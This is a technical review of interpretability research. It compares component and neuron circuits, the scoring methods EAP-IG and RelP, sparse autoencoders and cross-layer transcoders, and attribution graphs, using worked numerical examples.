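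About 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation were important for that operation alone, so Nikankin and colleagues treated the neuron circuit as four circuits, although they had treated the component circuit as one. Both descriptions fit the same model because an MLP block that contains separate neurons for addition and subtraction is important for both operations. A node that stands for the whole block can't show that the two operations use different parts of it. The same distinction explains the low reuse, since two subtraction problems with answers in different ranges rely on different neurons even though they use the same blocks.

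Li and Subramani found a similar concentration in MLP blocks in Llama-3.2-3B. Of the 17 components common to all six task circuits, 14 were MLP blocks. Half of the model's 28 MLP blocks therefore appeared in every circuit, compared with three of its 672 attention heads. Superposition would make this sharing even more likely, because one block could then hold features from many tasks.

### How much of the reversal is arithmetic

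Moving from components to neurons multiplied the number of nodes by roughly 300 to 1,000, depending on the model. This increase does not by itself mean that reuse must fall, because the size of each example's circuit is set as a percentage of the nodes. If nodes were chosen at random, each would have a one in ten chance of entering a circuit, whether there were 234 nodes or 239,616. Such a node would appear in about 100 of the 1,000 examples and almost never in 500. Reuse by chance is therefore close to zero for both components and neurons, and 3.9 per cent is well above it. If the same neurons were used for every example, reuse could be 100 per cent.

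The SAE test supports this. When Li and Subramani repeated it on three tasks with dictionaries four times as large, reuse stayed the same on two tasks and fell slightly on the third, addition.

Grouping neurons into blocks raises reuse. If each example relies on a different random 1,000 neurons in a block of 10,000, no neuron comes near the 50 per cent cutoff, so reuse among neurons is zero. But the block matters on every example, so its reuse is 100 per cent. High reuse of components therefore shows that the same blocks matter each time, but not that they do the same thing.

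In the Gemma models, high reuse was close to guaranteed. The top 10 per cent of 234 components is about 24 nodes, and Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks. EAP-IG ranked these blocks above almost every attention head, so the average circuit for an addition example contained 23.7 MLP blocks and 0.3 heads. If the method had picked 24 of the 26 blocks at random each time, every block would have appeared in about 92 per cent of examples, all 26 would have entered the task circuit, and reuse would have been 100 per cent. The measured 91 to 100 per cent therefore gives almost no information about how the model does any particular task.

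The same arithmetic limits the specificity gap. Two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, so their Jaccard index is at least 22/26, or 0.85. Removing either set leaves the model with two MLP blocks, and such a model is unlikely to be able to do any of the six tasks.

Llama-3.2-3B is a better test because its top 10 per cent contains 70 components, of which at most 28 can be MLP blocks. About 29 heads recurred in at least half of the addition examples. Almost none would do so by chance, so some of this consistency is real. But each task circuit still included more than half of the MLP blocks.

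Part of the reversal may therefore come from how much of the model the researchers removed. In Gemma 2 2B, the component experiment removed 24 MLP blocks containing about 221,000 neurons, roughly a hundred times the 2,242 in the average neuron circuit. Two other results suggest that size matters. When Li and Subramani let the top 30 per cent of neurons into each example's circuit, the specificity gap shrank from 29.4 to 18.1 points. When they kept only the top 1 per cent of components, the addition circuit became specific in most models. A cleaner comparison would remove the same number of neurons each time, once as whole blocks and once as scattered individual neurons.

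The random control rules out the possibility that a circuit does damage merely because it contains many nodes, but the circuit could still consist of general machinery, since removing a block that processes all text would also do far more harm than removing a random head. The specificity gap is meant to detect that case.

For components, the control is also hard to match because the random set has to come from outside the circuit. If an addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B has 24 MLP blocks, only two remain outside it, and in Llama-3.2-3B the addition circuit includes all 28. No matched set exists in these cases, so the necessity scores for components may partly reflect that MLP blocks matter more than attention heads. Neuron circuits leave enough neurons outside to draw from, and the specificity gap doesn't use random sets.

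Another model, OLMo-2-1B, gives a separate reason to be careful when interpreting reuse. The researchers built component circuits at ten points in its training, this time requiring a node to appear in 95 per cent of examples. Reuse was highest near the start, at 44 to 67 per cent, when the model's accuracy on addition, ARC and CopyColors was still near chance. A component circuit can evidently be consistent before the model has learned the task.

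### The scoring method and the task

Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with a second scoring method, relevance patching (RelP). Like EAP-IG, RelP multiplies a change in activation by a slope, but it starts from the corrupted prompt and computes the slope with simplified rules that hold attention patterns and normalisation fixed. The overlaps mentioned earlier are an average of 0.23 between EAP-IG and RelP component circuits for the same task, and 0.56 between EAP-IG component circuits for different tasks. Changing the scoring method therefore altered a component circuit more than changing the task did.

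The methods also selected different kinds of components. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition consisted entirely of MLP blocks, while 39 per cent of the RelP circuit was attention heads. Mean necessity for components fell from 0.56 with EAP-IG to 0.11 with RelP, so removing RelP's component circuits did only a little more damage than removing random sets. For neurons, mean necessity was 0.50 with RelP, almost the same as with EAP-IG. The neuron circuits still differed a lot between the two methods, with a Jaccard index above 0.3 only for addition.

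The specificity gaps, in points of accuracy, agreed better than the circuits did:

| Model | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 26.0 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 1.1 | 13.7 | 31.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | 0.1 | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.2 | 1.1 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.7 | −1.0 | 43.5 | 36.7 |

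Neuron circuits were more specific than component circuits in every model with both methods. This is the study's most robust result, since it held even where the methods disagreed about which nodes belonged in the circuit. The finding that component circuits have no specificity is less robust. It holds for the Llama and Qwen models, but in the Gemma models it depends on EAP-IG, which filled the circuits with MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B with RelP, neuron circuits were only about five points more specific than component circuits.

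### Does a shared component mean a shared algorithm?

Earlier studies had drawn a more hopeful conclusion from overlapping circuits. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared IOI with Colored Objects, a task in which GPT-2 Medium reads a list of objects and must give the colour of one. Of the 32 attention heads in either circuit, 25 were in both, a Jaccard index of 0.78. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy a name or colour from the prompt to the output. Merullo and colleagues concluded that the model uses largely the same procedure for both tasks.

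The researchers also had evidence beyond the overlap, from intervening on the model. In IOI, inhibition heads steer the copying heads away from the wrong name. On Colored Objects, these heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When the researchers made four heads attend to the wrong colours (three inhibition heads and one that suppresses whatever it attends to), accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent. This rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers supplied the information about which colours were wrong. Stronger evidence is that adjusting the inhibition heads made the copying heads attend less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit.

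Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, found that GPT-2 small uses some of the same heads to continue sequences of numerals, number words and months. Removing any one of three shared heads reduced performance on every task by more than a quarter. Among the components that do the same job in each task, they identified heads that detect members of a sequence and heads that pass on the most recent member. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, found that similar string-editing operations had overlapping circuits, which could be combined into more complex ones.

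Li and Subramani object that these studies don't distinguish a component that carries out a shared algorithm from one that every task needs. Their component circuits overlapped even for addition and ARC science questions, which have no obvious algorithm in common. But the objection applies less strongly to Merullo and colleagues, who counted only attention heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, most of the components shared by all six tasks were MLP blocks, so leaving those out removes much of the overlap that unrelated tasks would have anyway. Merullo and colleagues also note that a published circuit for choosing a year later than a given one has essentially no overlap with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small.

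A more direct test is to run one task's circuit on another task, as Hanna and colleagues did in GPT-2 small. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a category (e.g. diamonds are gems) had a Jaccard index of 0.58 over their nodes. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. Two versions of a task about choosing a larger number had a similar overlap of 0.64, and each circuit worked well on the other version. Overlap predicted whether a circuit would transfer only when it was very low or very high. It also depended on whether they compared nodes or edges. Every pair of tasks shared at least a quarter of its nodes, while the overlap between edges was often only 0.05 to 0.15.

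Even successful transfer leaves some doubt about what two tasks share. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) points out that when two tasks both end in a yes or no, a shared component may process the answer format rather than the evidence. This could also affect Li and Subramani's results, because CopyColors and both parts of ARC are multiple-choice tasks. Their RelP component circuits overlapped by 0.46 to 0.86.

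Li and Subramani offer another reading of their results, in which reuse is how the model works. Training may favour general operations that serve many behaviours, and the components common to all tasks would then be worth studying for their own sake. One of the three shared heads in Llama-3.2-3B fits this account. It directs 34 per cent of its attention to the digits in addition, 47 per cent to the true and false values in Boolean expressions, and 47 per cent to the names in IOI, so it may well perform the same operation, finding the relevant words, in all three tasks. The shared MLP blocks fit this account less well. If they did the same work for every task, the same neurons would probably matter each time, but the neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlap except between the two parts of ARC.

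## Autoencoders, transcoders and the meaning of an edge

The circuits that Li and Subramani compared were sets of nodes with no edges between them. Most explanations of a model also need edges. For example, the claim that "Dallas" activates "Texas" and "Texas" leads to "Austin" is mainly about what influences what. When the nodes are learned features, the meaning of an edge depends on whether the features come from an SAE, a per-layer transcoder or a cross-layer transcoder.

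### Edges between autoencoder features

To connect an SAE feature before an MLP block with one after it, an analyst has to trace the first feature's influence through the block's neurons. Each neuron responds nonlinearly, so no single weight links the two features.

Gradients are again much faster than removing features one at a time, though Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, note that they give lower-quality estimates. Dunefsky and colleagues write the gradient estimate as

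$$\text{edge} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

where $z$ is the activation of the earlier feature, $z'$ is that of the later one and $y$ is the activation of the MLP block. The last factor is the block's slope, which changes with the input.

Suppose the block has one neuron, which outputs $\max(0, A + B - 2)$, where $A$ and $B$ are the activations of two earlier features. A later feature C copies the neuron's output.

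| A | B | C | Slope | Estimated edge from A to C | Fall in C when A is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In the top two rows, A has the same activation, but its edge disappears because B has changed. In the bottom row, the estimate is three times the true effect because removing A takes the neuron past the point where it switches off.

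An SAE edge therefore describes one prompt, and sometimes only small changes to that prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues describe a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one input. From that edge, an analyst can't tell whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do. Averaging over many inputs gives a more general number, but that number doesn't show how important the connection was on any one input.

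### Replacing the MLP block

A transcoder avoids the block's slope by replacing the block with a sum of decoder vectors, each scaled by its feature's activation.

Take a source feature $s$ with activation $a_s$ and decoder vector $d_s$, and a target feature $t$ in a later layer with encoder vector $e_t$. Whether $t$ activates depends on the dot product of $e_t$ with the residual stream at its layer. The residual stream is a sum, so this dot product splits into one term for everything that earlier parts of the model wrote:

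$$h_t = e_t \cdot x_0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} e_t \cdot \mathrm{Attn} + \sum_s a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t) + \text{errors} + \text{constants}$$

Here $x_0$ is the token's embedding. The term for $s$ is its edge to $t$:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

If $d_s$ is (2, 0, 1) and $e_t$ is (1, 3, −1), the weight is their dot product, 1. The edge is this weight times the activation of $s$, so it is 4 on a prompt where $s$ has activation 4 and 0 on a prompt where $s$ is inactive. The weight depends only on the trained dictionaries, so an analyst can compute it without running a prompt.

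This simple form covers only influence within one token position. An edge from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence has to pass through attention heads. A head multiplies what it copies by a fixed matrix and by an attention weight, and the attention weight depends nonlinearly on the prompt. Layer normalisation also divides by a number that varies with the input. Analysts therefore run the model once, record the attention weights and normalisation factors, and hold them at those values. Every route from $s$ to $t$ that avoids other MLP blocks is now linear. With $J$ as the sum of these routes, the edge becomes

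$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, d_s^{\top} J\, e_t$$

Suppose an attention head attends to "Dallas" with weight 0.5 on one prompt and 0.1 on another. The part of the edge that runs through this head is then a fifth as large on the second prompt, even if the source activation stays the same. The weight of such an edge therefore applies only to the prompt on which it was computed.

As in the Dallas graph, holding attention fixed hides any influence that works by changing where a head attends. Ameisen and colleagues give a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because a head attends to the word that followed the first "Aunt". Their graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show what "Aunt" contributed. A missing edge is therefore weak evidence that one part of the model doesn't influence another.

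### Error nodes

Transcoders don't reproduce MLP outputs exactly. If a block outputs (4, 2) and its transcoder outputs (3, 2), the error is (1, 0). A target feature with encoder vector (2, 1) receives 10 from the real block, of which the transcoder's features supply 8 and the error supplies 2. The graph assigns this remainder to an error node, whose edges follow the same formula without an activation:

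$$\varepsilon = \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x), \qquad A_{\varepsilon \to t} = \varepsilon^{\top} J\, e_t$$

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an analyst tracing a path back from the output has to stop at an error node.

The graph describes what Ameisen and colleagues call a local replacement model. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, build the same kind of model for an image generator and list its three substitutions:

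- each normalisation step keeps the scale it had on this input;
- each attention block keeps the attention weights it had on this input;
- each MLP block gives way to its transcoder plus the recorded error.

The result matches the original model's output exactly on that input, but this is no evidence that the dictionary is good. A dictionary whose features never activated would give the same exact match, because the error nodes would contain the whole computation.

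A harder test leaves out the errors and lets attention respond normally. For an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that their largest CLT then predicted the same next token as the original model on half of the prompts. They used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence.

Errors can also be large within a graph. In Mazur and colleagues' pruned graphs, features carried 46 per cent of the input to a target feature for image content, and error nodes carried 30 per cent. For text targets, features carried 84 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a user hid a request for malware by scrambling its letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

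### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

A per-layer transcoder approximates the MLP output of layer $\ell$ from that layer's features alone, and a CLT from those of earlier layers too:

$$\text{per-layer: } \hat{y}_\ell = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\, z_\ell \qquad\qquad \text{cross-layer: } \hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, z_k$$

A CLT feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, and its edge to a target adds up everything it writes before the target's layer:

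$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(d_s^{\,\ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell \to t}\, e_t$$

This matters because models often write the same information repeatedly. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so information from earlier layers becomes a smaller share of it unless later layers amplify that information.

Suppose the MLP block in layer 1 writes 1 unit in the "Texas" direction, and the blocks in layers 2 and 3 each add as much in that direction as they read. Layer 2 reads 1 and adds 1, and layer 3 reads 2 and adds 2, so a "say Austin" feature in layer 4 reads a total of 4.

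| | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" nodes | three, with activations 1, 1 and 2 | one, with activation 1 |
| Edges into "say Austin" | 1, 1 and 2 | 1 × (1 + 1 + 2) = 4 |
| Longest path from the first "Texas" node to "say Austin" | 3 edges | 1 edge |
| Average path, weighted by strength | 2 edges | 1 edge |

Both graphs fully explain the input to "say Austin". But an analyst who counts nodes would report three intermediate steps from the per-layer graph and one from the cross-layer graph. The graphs also predict different results if the analyst switches off the MLP block in layer 2. The per-layer graph predicts that "Texas" falls to 2, because layer 3 then has only 1 unit to copy. The cross-layer graph predicts 3, because its single feature still writes 2 units at layer 3. In this invented model, the per-layer prediction is right.

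Merging nodes with the same label would remove the disagreement about the number of steps here, but it isn't always enough for real graphs. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model to complete the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to". Their per-layer graph had a path of length 7 through "Copenhagen" features alone, which the cross-layer graph collapsed into features in layer 1. The per-layer graph also showed "Copenhagen" features activating "Denmark" features, after which the two kinds of feature reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph didn't show this interaction.

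The two-step account of the Dallas prompt has held up better. In a 2025 replication, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode report that Gemma 2 2B activates "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features, with shortcuts directly from Dallas to Austin. This matches the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the existence of a distinct intermediate concept is a safer conclusion than the number of steps.

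Both types of graph are in common use. The public software from Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues first supported per-layer transcoders and later added CLTs. A CLT needs many more decoder weights than per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip.

### Comparisons of reconstruction

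Researchers mostly compare dictionaries by how well they approximate activations. Dunefsky and colleagues trained SAEs and transcoders on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, then replaced one MLP block's output with each dictionary's version. With the same number of active features, transcoders harmed the model's predictions no more than SAEs did, and sometimes less. The comparison may favour transcoders slightly, because the researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both.

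They also tried to interpret 50 features of each type from Pythia-410M without knowing which was which:

| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretable, but tied to a single token whatever the context | 6 | 16 |

A difference of three features in 50 could easily be chance. The gap in the last row is larger, and 35 transcoder features depended on context, compared with 22 SAE features.

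*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for transcoders, especially a "skip" version that adds a linear map from the MLP input to its output. The skip version had lower reconstruction error and more interpretable features. Transcoders were just as prone as SAEs to absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases that a general feature should cover. For example, a "US cities" feature might stop responding to New York.

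Mazur and colleagues compared SAEs and transcoders in FLUX.1, an image generator. They trained both with the same architecture and settings at three depths, separately for text and image content. Transcoders matched or modestly beat SAEs in all six cases. Even a tie is a good result for a transcoder, because the SAE receives the MLP output it has to reproduce, while the transcoder has to predict that output from the MLP's input.

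None of these comparisons built the same circuit once from SAE features and once from transcoder features. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* includes no circuit experiments, but it predicts that skip transcoders will give better circuits because their error is lower. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues later tested part of this prediction in GPT-2. Skip transcoders again had lower reconstruction error, but their graphs didn't generally explain more of the output. Skip transcoders did somewhat better in a small Llama model. These results suggest that lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a better graph.

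### Comparisons of the graphs themselves

Ameisen and colleagues score a graph by how much it depends on error nodes. They rescale the sizes of the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, then multiply these values along a path to get its strength. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens instead of ending in an error node. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the direct input to important nodes comes from sources other than error nodes.

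| Dictionaries with 10 million features | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |

The CLT seems to explain far more than the per-layer transcoders by replacement score, but their completeness scores are almost equal. Path length probably accounts for most of this discrepancy. If errors supply about a fifth of every node's input, each extra step loses a fifth of the remaining influence. A rough calculation gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 for the CLT and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 for the per-layer transcoders, both close to the measured replacement scores.

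So the CLT explains each node only slightly better, and most of its advantage comes from having fewer nodes in a row. This is a real benefit if the model itself uses that few steps. If the model uses more, the CLT scores higher for leaving some out.

The same caution applies to the replication by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, who trained CLTs and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 with roughly equal numbers of parameters. CLTs generally had higher replacement scores at a given sparsity, though per-layer transcoders were "not dramatically worse". *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These figures come from different models and prompts than Anthropic's, so they don't show that the newer CLTs are better.

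How much a CLT relies on features from earlier layers also depends on the token. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained CLTs on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The CLTs captured about 85 to 95 per cent of the variation in MLP outputs. For tokens that represent patches of an image, most of a layer's reconstructed output came from that layer's own features. For the token that summarises the whole image, it came from features spread over many earlier layers. Switching to per-layer transcoders would therefore probably change the graph more for the summary token.

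Very few studies ask whether a different dictionary changes the explanation of a behaviour. One partial case is Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, which uses a CLT to study how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. An earlier study had found neurons that suppress years before the given one and promote years after it. Some CLT features fitted that description only loosely:

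- one promoted years above about 60 whatever the starting year, so it would support 62 even after 90;
- one worked only for starting years from 6 to 14, promoting years from about 10 to 30 and suppressing later ones;
- some tracked whether a number was odd or even, which doesn't help with the task.

The neuron account describes a comparison between two years, while the CLT account looks more like a collection of partial rules. The dictionary may not be the only cause of this difference. Goodfire selected its features from a single prompt, whereas the earlier study combined many. A feature chosen because it matters for 1711 is more likely to be specific to years near 11.

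Mazur and colleagues tested whether edges help an analyst choose which features to change. FLUX.1 often draws a stop sign red when asked for a white one. The researchers suppressed a "red" feature together with three others, and compared ways of choosing the three. Choosing them from the attribution graph produced the requested colour in 82.1 per cent of images. Choosing features that tend to be active alongside "red", which needs no edges and would work equally well with an SAE, produced it in 76.7 per cent, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In this test the edges helped mainly with avoiding side effects, as the graph-based choices destroyed the object in 13.8 per cent of images, against 21.7 per cent for the other method.

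### Does the transcoder follow the model's route?

A transcoder can produce the right output by a method the model doesn't use. Shi and colleagues treat showing that a substitute works as a different level of claim from explaining the model causally. An example in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, is a model that computes absolute values. Two neurons can do this exactly, one for positive inputs and one for negative, but a transcoder trained on the same inputs and outputs can learn a different mechanism.

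Addition may be a realistic example. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for the same task instead contain "lookup table" features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. According to the replication, transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure into many separate features.

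Some of this fragmentation is unavoidable, as Ameisen and colleagues explain. Each feature adds up separate contributions from the two numbers and activates if the total is high enough. A feature that activates for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also activate for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The model's own neurons have the same limit. The model therefore likely uses an intermediate step, but the dictionary may misdescribe it.

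Skipping layers creates a further risk. Suppose a model receives three inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1. Layer 1 computes $p$, which is 1 if $a$ and $b$ are both 1. Layer 2 computes $r$, which is 1 if $p$ and $c$ are both 1. A CLT can reproduce both outputs with two features in layer 1:

$$u = \max(0,\; a + b - c - 1), \qquad v = \max(0,\; a + b + c - 2)$$

Feature $u$ writes $p$, and feature $v$ writes both $p$ and $r$.

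| Inputs | Output of the real model | Active per-layer features | Active cross-layer features |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = b = 1$, $c = 0$ | $p$ | $p$ | $u$ |
| $a = b = c = 1$ | $p$ and $r$ | $p$ and $r$ | $v$ |
| any other | none | none | none |

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is correct on every input and never needs more than one active feature, while per-layer transcoders sometimes need two. Training penalises active features, so it favours the CLT's solution. But the CLT's graph has no path from $p$ to $r$, even though the model computes $r$ from $p$.

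*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, demonstrates this failure in a Boolean toy model whose true circuit is known. The CLTs represented multi-step circuits as sums of single-step ones, and widely used sparsity penalties favoured this representation. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, in which per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. The toy result is strong evidence that the failure can happen, but how often it happens in large models is still unclear.

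Testing the dictionary on unfamiliar inputs would catch some of these failures, but not all. Lange, who worked on the paper, points out that two models can multiply any pair of numbers correctly by different methods, such as repeated addition and the method taught in school.

The main reply to the objection comes from interventions on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The influence predicted by the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, so the graphs do contain information about the model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was computing 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a first number ending in 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91.

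Interventions on FLUX.1 also support some negative edges. Mazur and colleagues found a feature, active on the word "dog", that seemed to inhibit "cat" features. Suppressing the dog features alone turned a dog into a cat in only one of 36 images. Suppressing them less strongly while also reversing the inhibiting feature turned the dog into a cat in 36 per cent of images. The difference in suppression strength makes the comparison imperfect, but the result is what one would expect from the graph.

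These experiments test some edges much better than others. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method almost guarantees agreement for direct edges, because it holds attention fixed and adds the feature's own decoder vector to the model. Effects further along the path are a more informative test. The method also fixes the MLP outputs across the range of layers where they intervene, so those layers cannot respond to one another. In the Boolean example, removing everything $v$ writes would switch off $r$, as the CLT graph predicts, even though the graph has the wrong route. Removing only $p$ from the real model would expose the mistake, because $r$ would switch off while the CLT graph predicts that it stays on.

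In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues compared how the local replacement model and the original model respond to the same disturbance. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The agreement worsened over further layers. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar directional agreement. Their errors were smaller one layer after the disturbance, but grew slightly faster in the largest dictionaries. Per-layer graphs avoid the mistake of skipping a step, but this test gives little reason to think they are more faithful overall.

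## Are learned features better units than neurons?

Dictionaries take a lot of compute to train, and they always leave part of the activation unexplained. A model's own neurons have neither problem, but researchers mostly avoided them because neuron circuits seemed too large and too hard to read. Much of the evidence about size came from a 2024 experiment in which learned features gave much smaller circuits than neurons did. When other researchers repeated the task in 2026 with a different definition of a neuron, the two kinds of unit gave circuits of about the same size.

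### A hundred features against 1,500 neurons

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small six-layer model. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do", even though the nearest noun is plural. The researchers trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. They scored each feature with integrated gradients, the same kind of averaged slope that EAP-IG uses, and kept the features above a threshold. For comparison, they scored and selected neurons in the same way.

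Their faithfulness score measures how much of the model's preference for the correct verb a circuit recovers:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the strength of the preference, measured in the circuit $C$, in the full model $M$, and in a model with every unit set to its average value ($\varnothing$). If these three values are 3, 4 and 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75.

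Fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of the model's preference, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. Removing just a few features also eliminated the model's ability to do the task, compared with hundreds of neurons.

These counts are biased in favor of features, because a feature circuit can also contain error nodes. Each error node is a vector with hundreds of coordinates, yet it counts as one node, just as a single neuron does. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, so they repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did limited harm, but removing those for the residual stream disrupted the model so severely that no circuit could recover its full performance.

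The circuit the researchers interpreted was also much less faithful than the headline result. The figure of 100 nodes is an average over four versions of the task. For the version with the athlete and the managers, Marks and colleagues set a high threshold to keep the labelling manageable, which left 86 nodes with a faithfulness of 0.21, so the circuit covers about a fifth of the behaviour. Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others recognise the clause in the middle and help carry the subject's number past it. This account is plausible, and the circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" shares over 85 per cent of its features with this one.

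### Which coordinates count as neurons

Marks and colleagues called any single coordinate of an activation vector a neuron, whether it came from the residual stream, an attention output or an MLP output. The term usually covers only the numbers that an MLP block produces by mapping its input to a longer list and applying a nonlinear function. A matrix called the down-projection then turns these numbers into the block's output.

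Suppose a block has two neurons and four output coordinates. Neuron 1 writes in the direction (1, −2, 1, 3) and neuron 2 in the direction (2, 1, −1, 1).

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Block output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 2 | 0 | (2, −4, 2, 6) |
| Prompt B | 0 | 2 | (4, 2, −2, 2) |

Only one neuron is active on each prompt, but all four output coordinates change. Describing what the block does on prompt A takes one node if the units are neurons but four if they are output coordinates, and the same four are involved on prompt B. Output coordinates therefore make the block's computation look larger and less specific than it is.

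In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested both definitions on the agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B. When they scored units with integrated gradients, circuits of true neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, though SAE features still did somewhat better. Switching to RelP closed this gap, and RelP needs only one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients needed ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb.

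The tie therefore depends on both the definition of a neuron and the scoring method. With the old definition, features do much better than neurons under either scoring method, and with the new one they still do slightly better under integrated gradients. RelP also improved the circuits made from SAE features of MLP outputs, but only a little, so using it helps neurons more than features.

The 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B aren't directly comparable with the 100 features in Pythia-70M, because Llama is more than a hundred times larger and its circuit of MLP neurons leaves out attention. The fairer comparison is between neurons and features within Llama on the same task. Arora and colleagues report supporting results from two Gemma 2 models with a different set of SAEs.

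Neuron circuits become much larger once edges are included. The researchers started from the top 1,000 neurons, with up to about 500,000 possible edges between them, and tested how many edges they could delete. The best method reached a faithfulness of just over 80 per cent with about 100,000 edges, which is too many for anyone to read in a diagram.

### Dallas again, with neurons

Arora and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons. From these they picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder.

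To test the groups, the researchers multiplied each one's activations by a number between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's top prediction. The prediction changed for every group except "state". When they suppressed "Texas", the model named capitals of other states, as Claude had. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting just one neuron from the "say a capital" group switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

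The two-step account of this prompt thus holds up with a different model and a different kind of unit. The interventions are the best evidence for it, although Arora and colleagues chose the multiplier separately for each group. The diagram is weaker evidence because they already knew which groups to look for and set aside 234 of the 257 neurons. A different analyst could have picked another 23 and drawn a different diagram.

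### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons and learned features can give similar circuits, this may be because many of the features are copies of neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for such copies in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

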